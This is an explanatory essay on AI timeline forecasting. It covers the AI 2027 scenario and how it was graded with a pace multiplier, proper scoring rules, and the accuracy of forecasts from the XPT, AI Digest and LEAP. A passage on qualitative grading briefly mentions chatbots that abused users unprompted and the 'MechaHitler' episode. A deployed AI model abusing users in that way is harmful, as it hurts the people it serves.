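| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, by July | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers exaggerated how far the forecasts moved after AI 2027 was published, by comparing its authors' original most likely year, 2027, with their new medians. Forecasts like these have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year comes well before the median. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

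titotal thinks that nobody should base important decisions on a simulation that lacks strong theoretical support or a good fit to past data. Extra parameters can make such a simulation worse, because 11 data points can't show which parameters are right. The modellers answered that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. titotal would rather people chose plans that work under very different timelines. The modellers agree with that advice, but note that a person still needs some idea of the probabilities to know which timelines a plan should cover.

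The history of these forecasts partly supports the modellers. titotal could find the interpolation bug, and the modellers could measure its effect. Neither would have been possible if Lifland had simply announced a date. But making the simulation reliable required critics willing to read the code as well as published code, and many more people saw the 2027 dates than the corrections.

A faulty simulation can also distort the judgment that is supposed to correct it. Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024. Early results from the AI 2027 simulation helped lower it to 2032 and then 2031. It returned to 2035 after he corrected that simulation and saw early results from its replacement. His judgment still protected him from some of the error. In April 2025 he put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than either method did, because he suspected mistakes he hadn't found. The corrected time-horizon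 method later gave November 2029. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* warns that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Forecasters should therefore publish both the simulation's date and their adjusted date, and explain the difference, as Lifland does.

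## Writing a scenario and measuring reality against it

The simulation behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) produces dates but doesn't describe what companies and governments do in the meantime. The scenario does this in a story that runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", whereas planners usually write several scenarios to find out which of their plans would work in each, and don't have to think any one of them likely.

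### Scenarios for testing plans

Sarma and colleagues recommend the planners' approach for AGI. They point out that defence officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The officials choose contingencies that are plausible and serious, especially those the country has no plan for.

Someone planning for AI could start from the positions that Sarma and colleagues describe. AGI arrives between the late 2020s and the early 2030s if present methods are enough, between the mid-2030s and the 2040s if developers need some new ideas, and in the 2050s or later if deep learning reaches a fundamental limit. The technology could also advance quickly while businesses are slow to adopt it.

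The planner then checks how well each policy would work in each of these futures. A government team that can test AI systems is useful in all of them. Strict safety rules in the next few years make sense mainly if AGI is near, while waiting for signs of job losses before helping workers makes sense mainly if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues would therefore fund the testing team now and review the other policies as evidence comes in. They suggest signs that should prompt a review, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They also warn against treating these signs as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on difficult benchmarks without much change in policy.

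Planners sometimes need probabilities. Suppose a testing team costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if AGI arrives by 2039. The team is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives about 20%, and most people who expect AGI sooner give more, so planners can fund the team without agreeing on an exact number. But a programme that costs $60 million and prevents the same harm needs a chance above 30%, so the median LEAP expert would reject it while Kokotajlo would accept it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if planners leave out probabilities entirely, officials can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

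### How AI 2027 came about

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and rewrote it the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Of the scenario's two endings, only the "race" ending is their forecast, because they wrote it according to what seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the "slowdown" ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control.

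The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever American company is in the lead.

| Date | Event in AI 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents that can order food or add up a spreadsheet go on sale, but struggle to find users |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research |
| January 2027 | AI triples OpenBrain's progress on algorithms |
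| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder |
| August 2027 | It has an AI that does all AI research better than people |
| December 2027 | It has superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

AI 2027 is much less certain about the later rows. It forecasts 2025 and 2026 largely by extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI begins to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and AI 2027 says the changes it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

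People took the scenario seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written another in August 2021. According to AI 2027, the earlier scenario got many things wrong but predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports, and models that reason in writing before they answer, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is impressive, but it covers only one scenario, and the list of successes comes from a team that includes its author.

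Critics have called AI 2027 science fiction. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the content was his best guess at what would happen, and that his co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) also defends the scenario as a planning exercise, comparing it to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody can predict a war precisely. This is a good reason to publish a scenario, but it doesn't support the dates, because a war game can be useful even if the war never happens. The response adds that several scenarios would be better than one. AI Futures Project held a contest for alternatives,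 and titotal, who found the bug in its simulation, entered a story called "Slopworld" that he says is not a forecast.

### Why added detail misleads readers

Adding a detail to a story can make it easier to believe, even though it can't make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

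Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which probably made it easier to imagine.

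People made the mistake less often when they estimated counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader of AI 2027 could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them China steals a leading AI model in early 2027.

Reading several scenarios causes a different problem by making many futures seem more likely at once. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries. The specialists then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and who were generally the better forecasters, than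 among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't fully correct them. Suppose a forecaster gives three futures 50%, 30% and 20%, then raises these to 60%, 50% and 40% after a scenario exercise. Dividing by the new total of 150% produces 40%, 33% and 27%. The forecaster now considers the three futures closer to equally likely, only because someone described them vividly. The distortion matters less to planners who only want to know whether a policy works in each future.

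#### Six steps at 80%

The table lists six linked events, loosely based on AI 2027. Each has an invented 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Event | Chance that the story is right so far |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents go on sale and struggle to find users | 80% |
| AI makes a company's progress on algorithms 50% faster | 64% |
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | 51% |
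| China steals a leading American model | 41% |
| An American company has a superhuman coder | 33% |
| An AI that beats people at all AI research follows within six months | 26% |

If a scenario has six events, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all six happen is only 26%. The last event is more likely than that if it could also happen without the others. If it has a 30% chance when any of the first five fails to happen, its total probability is 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 46%.

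A critic can't dismiss AI 2027's forecast of automated research just because the full story is improbable. The AI Futures Project concedes that the events under the scenario's heading "China Wakes Up" had not happened by August 2026. The story as written is therefore false, but that is little evidence of when an American company will automate its coding.

### From a scenario to a pace multiplier

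Since the complete story was never likely to come true, Kokotajlo uses it to measure speed. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, he estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates. The estimate is a pace multiplier:

*m* = real progress / predicted progress over the same period.

For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test that OpenAI later abandoned, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so *m* = 0.19.

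For a quantity that grows exponentially, the grader should count doublings. Suppose a scenario has the time horizon growing from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, and the horizon actually reaches 4 hours. Progress was then 20% of what the scenario predicted if measured in hours (3 / 15), but 50% if measured in doublings (2 / 4). The 50% figure is better for rescaling dates, because the scenario would have put the horizon at 4 hours halfway through the year.

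If *s* is the date when the scenario begins and *d* is the date of an event in it, the rescaled date is

*s* + (*d* − *s*) / *m*.

Dividing by *m* stretches the time between the start of the scenario and each event.

### The gradings of February and August 2026

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Individual measures varied widely.

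| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, as of October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | The simulation's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably none substantially larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

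The poor result on SWE-bench Verified is partly due to the benchmark's faulty tests, which limit scores in practice to about 84%, just below the predicted 85%. The time-horizon result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The pace was 1.04 against the simulation but 0.66 against the mistaken graph first published with AI 2027. The simulation better reflects what the authors believed, but AI 2027 showed readers the graph in April 2025.

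The AI Futures Project found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. As predicted, agents that could book a trip went on sale in 2025 but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. The project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead to be two months at most.

Rescaling the dates takes only the formula. AI 2027 begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027. At *m* = 0.65, the takeoff begins at

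2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.65 = 2027.94,

and ends at

2025.25 + (2028 − 2025.25) / 0.65 = 2029.48.

The takeoff therefore runs from late 2027 to mid-2029 and lasts about 18 months instead of 12. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years. When they included this slowdown in a newer simulation, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

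By August 2026, their estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. The table applies the formula to these figures without the allowance for slower growth.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
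| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

(The AI Futures Project uses the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for the automated coder. The superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar, arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, which becomes about November 2027 at a pace of 75%.)

The authors changed what they graded, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that amount. In August they dropped the computing-power predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench Verified prediction that had been so far off. They also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data, and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the present pace, but finding out whether the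 pace has changed would require grading both dates by the same method.

### How the graders' choices affect the result

The figure of 65% depends on how the authors averaged the predictions in February. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the formula, a pace of 58% puts the start of the takeoff in April 2028 and a pace of 84% puts it in May 2027, so the averaging method can move the start of the takeoff by 11 months and the arrival of superintelligence by about a year and a half.

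The results differ so much because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed an average of only about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. The authors prefer the average by category because they are mainly unsure how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. That seems right, since a forecast of AI capabilities shouldn't score well mainly because it predicted computing power correctly. Their choice would be more convincing if they had set the weights when they published the scenario, before they knew which result each method would give.

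Measuring reality against a scenario is also harder when its authors revise their estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 predicted how much AI would speed up the software side of AI research. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, and the scenario's authors lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. Their revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025 (AI Futures Project, 2026).

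Suppose a forecaster estimates in April that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and predicts 1.5 times by December. In December the estimate is still 1.2, so there has been no progress measured from the original April estimate. But if the true April figure was 1.0, the speed-up grew by 0.2 of the predicted 0.3, or 67% of the predicted pace. The first comparison shows how far AI is behind schedule, while the second is better for estimating how quickly it is progressing.

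In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors said that the very low pace for this measure, 17%, came mostly from such a change of mind. (The author also wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%.) The authors think the low figure arguably makes their forecast look worse than it was, but they kept it in the average.

The AI Futures Project wrote the predictions, chose the measures, interpreted anything vague and graded the results. Some of the qualitative passages were also too easy to be much of a test. The project says that its description of how companies train their models was already true when AI 2027 came out. Other passages left room for interpretation. AI 2027 predicted no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, in which chatbots abused users unprompted. The later "MechaHitler" episode was partly the result of what users asked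 a chatbot for, and the project found it unclear whether it counted.

Their grading of China's position is more troubling. The scenario puts the best Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026. One copy of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a measured gap of about four months and calls the prediction "basically right". The copy on the AI Futures Project's blog gives about seven months and the same verdict. Both figures are fairly close to six, and the first copy argues that the index probably understates the gap. Still, it is hard to show that a prediction was wrong when the forecasters haven't said how large an error they would accept.

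To their credit, the authors publish their grades in a spreadsheet, report the averages they don't prefer and admit clear misses. For example, they gave OpenBrain better protection against hackers and insiders than they think real companies have. Their worst quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they now wonder whether the survey they chose was a good measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. An outside grader with a fixed list of predictions and weights could settle most of these objections with little effort.

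### The year that the early grades don't test

The predictions that the authors could grade by August 2026 come mainly from the part of AI 2027 that extends existing trends. The takeoff depends instead on AI speeding up AI research enough to compress years of progress into months. Someone who expected steady progress with no takeoff would have predicted much the same for 2025.

Early agreement should therefore change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose a reader gives a takeoff before 2030 a 30% chance. She thinks events in 2025 had an 80% chance of roughly matching AI 2027 if a takeoff is coming, and a 70% chance if it isn't. After seeing the match, her probability should be

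0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 33%.

If she had thought the match equally likely in both cases, her probability would stay at 30%.

The formula also applies one multiplier to both phases, although they could run at very different speeds relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75%, the takeoff begins in August 2027. The authors estimate that the events of 2027 could run up to five times faster or slower, which puts superintelligence anywhere between October 2027 and August 2032. That range of almost five years matters far more than whether the pace so far has been 70% or 90%.

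Even if measured time horizons keep up with the scenario now, they may fall behind later, because the predicted path becomes steeper. The simulation's central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best figure in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to 120 hours takes 5.3 doublings in less than eight months, or one about every six and a half weeks. That is roughly twice as fast as the fastest trend METR had measured. A newer simulation from the same team, when adjusted to match AI 2027's speed, requires a horizon of about a year by the same date. The two paths lead to the same takeoff but differ by a factor of about 17, so the same measured horizon can be ahead of schedule on one and far behind on the other.

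The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In February it expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo noted that the rescaled scenario and his simulation gave similar dates for the automated coder. The two dates are not independent, because he also helped write the scenario. He moved his forecast only one month earlier in response to the scenario's pace.

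## Scoring forecasts against what happened

An analyst can use a pace multiplier to grade a single scenario, but comparing many people's probability forecasts requires a method that scores each probability against its outcome. Forecasters must expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score both work this way.

### Two scores that reward honesty

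Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²,

log loss = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69.

Both are proper scoring rules, like the one behind LEAP's accuracy prizes. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

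*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when *p* = *q*. Her expected log loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so this loss is also lowest when she reports *q*.

Absolute error, which rewarded rounding 51% up to 100% in the volcano example, is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, her average error is 0.42 if she reports 30%, but only 0.30 if she reports 0%.

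The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, penalize confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who said 0% has an infinite log loss. The logarithmic score therefore better distinguishes forecasters who disagree about how unlikely something is, but one careless answer can ruin a forecaster's average.

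A forecaster can lower an average Brier score in two ways. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls them calibration and resolution in its prompt for language models. Resolution here means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, rather than settling a question. In an invented example, three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 20 of the events happen. Farah gives every event a 20% probability. Goran and Hana both pick out 20 events as likely. Of those, 14 happen, as do 6 of the other 80.

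| Forecaster | The 20 likely events | The other 80 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farah | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Goran | 70% | 7.5% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.098 |
| Hana | 95% | 1% | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.113 |

The Brier score equals the share of events that happened times the share that didn't (0.16 here), plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. Farah's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which events to prepare for. Hana is overconfident, but she still scores better than Farah because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

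### Olympiad gold at 2.3%

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

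If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes/no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Their log losses are −ln 0.023 = 3.8 and −ln 0.086 = 2.5. The groups look almost equally bad on the Brier score, but the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability (0.086 / 0.023 = 3.7). Log loss reflects this ratio directly, because the difference between the two losses is the ratio's natural logarithm.

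One surprise doesn't show that somebody forecasts badly, but three other AI questions had similar results. They were about language models' best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (the broad exam of academic knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' log loss | Experts' log loss |
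| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Both groups had a much worse log loss than the 0.69 they would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. These figures overstate how badly the groups did, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who failed to foresee that was bound to do badly on all four.

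### The rest of the XPT's scores

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference.

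The climate questions partly explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did.

| Measure, 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

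The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both climate and AI, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. This may be because specialists in general tend to expect a lot from their own field. If so, the AI results are weaker evidence that AI experts understood something the superforecasters had missed.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so the participants did have skill. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. For someone hiring ten forecasters, combining their answers therefore matters more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

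The individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend extrapolation.

#### Why the choice of questions matters

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast is very hard to beat on such questions.

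Suppose a tournament has ten questions about dramatic events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon. The algorithm gives each event a 0% chance, and a forecaster gives each 5%. If none happens, the algorithm gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025. If one happens, the algorithm averages 0.10 and the forecaster 0.0925, so the forecaster wins without having known which event would happen. The algorithm's loss under the logarithmic score would then be infinite. A single event can therefore reverse the ranking, but a rare event may not happen within three years.

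The XPT's overall result is also weak evidence about AI forecasting in particular. A no-change forecast for MATH or MMLU in 2022 would have given no probability to the rise in scores that followed, while the participants gave it at least some. The no-change algorithm would probably have ranked near the bottom in a tournament made up only of AI benchmarks. Trend extrapolation is a stronger competitor on such questions, and tournament organizers can test it fairly by recording, before the forecasts come in, which data points the algorithm will use and how it will extend them.

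### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasters did much better on AI benchmarks in AI Digest's survey of winter 2024–2025, the one whose persuasion question became void when OpenAI changed its policy. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked where a set of measures would stand at the end of 2025. It found its 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less.

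They also expected fast progress. Half put high-level machine intelligence at 2030 or earlier, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. (The survey's wording, as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* gives it, covered "every cognitive task". That is a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which includes physical work and which Epoch AI's write-up uses instead.)

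The last column of the table divides the gain that the median respondent predicted by the gain that occurred.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Predicted gain / real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI-research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
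| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Epoch AI judges that the median forecast was about right on every benchmark except Cybench. That judgment is fair for three of them but now doubtful for OSWorld, because Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its post. The change doubled the forecasters' error to nearly 13 points.

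The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said scored about 24%. That was already above the median forecast made before the announcement, even though respondents were predicting the score a year ahead. Forecasts made afterwards had a median about 10% too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after. The combined median of 40% therefore mixes forecasts that were far too low with a larger number that were slightly too high. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, the survey's median would have been much too low.

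Some of the outcomes are also inexact. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. On SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts were too high, Epoch AI doubts that faulty tests held scores down, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests did matter, because it implies a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

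#### What went wrong on hacking and revenue

The survey gave respondents an outdated best score for Cybench, 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, but the organisers didn't know. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point rise from 45%, their forecast would have been 72% and their error 10 points instead of 20. Epoch AI read the written rationales and found two more causes of the error. Some respondents mentioned the test's difficulty but didn't extend the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

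The revenue baseline was out of date too, because it used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. The companies' total revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times that year. A better baseline would therefore have removed less than half of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth, even though they already expected unusually fast AI progress.

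By contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

Three yes/no questions about dangerous capabilities provide a small test of the respondents' probabilities. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its Preparedness Framework rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers had expected to void the weapons question after OpenAI changed its framework, but they resolved all three as "yes". The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. With only three questions, one outcome can change that result. If the weapons question had resolved as "no", the average would have been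 0.12.

#### Ranges as well as medians

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If respondents are well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should contain the correct answer.

| Measure | Ranges given | Share that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
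| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

The average across the seven measures is about 77%, which looks very good, but it rests on seven outcomes rather than 906 separate tests. Everyone who forecast revenue was scored against the same surprising result, and slower sales that year would have made the same people look better calibrated. Measuring one person's calibration takes dozens of outcomes.

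### Short and long timelines, same score

The most useful result for judging AGI forecasts is that AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence in 2030 or earlier scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. That gap is tiny compared with the range of scores on the leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI found that chance could easily produce it (p = 0.39).

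People who expected AGI sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about whether an AI that passes these tests is close to doing a whole job.

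The AI Futures Project says that since respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to reach human-level intelligence that year. The inference is naive because respondents who gave later dates did just as well on the same benchmarks, so the argument supports their dates equally.

Ajeya Cotra came 3rd out of 413 in one-year forecasting, and three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. But by the AI Futures Project's own grading, events have moved more slowly than in the scenario that some of the same staff wrote. The rankings therefore don't show that one-year forecasting is easier for people who expect AGI soon.

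The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks than the XPT's participants had, but the comparison isn't fair because they forecast one year ahead instead of nearly three, they answered after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most had seen o3. The results therefore don't show whether the AI Digest respondents would have beaten the superforecasters in 2022.

### LEAP's coding forecast

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, has already made another large error. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years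 earlier than the median expert had expected.

The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader's comment under its post gives a reason for some caution. The problem set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and the forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. A standard 95% interval for five successes out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low, but by about three problems, and a score on a new set of problems could be lower. (The question resolves on the best score, so its answer can't fall below 33%.)

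Todd, who sits on the panel, gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, though he may be using a different set of problems. His own forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was too low on either figure, but it was well above the average forecast of every group on the panel.

Several of the panel's other forecasts have also fallen behind events. Todd compares them with results up to October 2026:

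- He forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most of the panel gave. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

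Todd chose these questions himself, and they don't amount to a full scoring of the panel. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Predictions of little change also did well in the XPT, except on AI benchmarks.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. If a forecaster sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points per step, the forecast will be far too low within a few steps.

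### From one-year questions to the date of AGI

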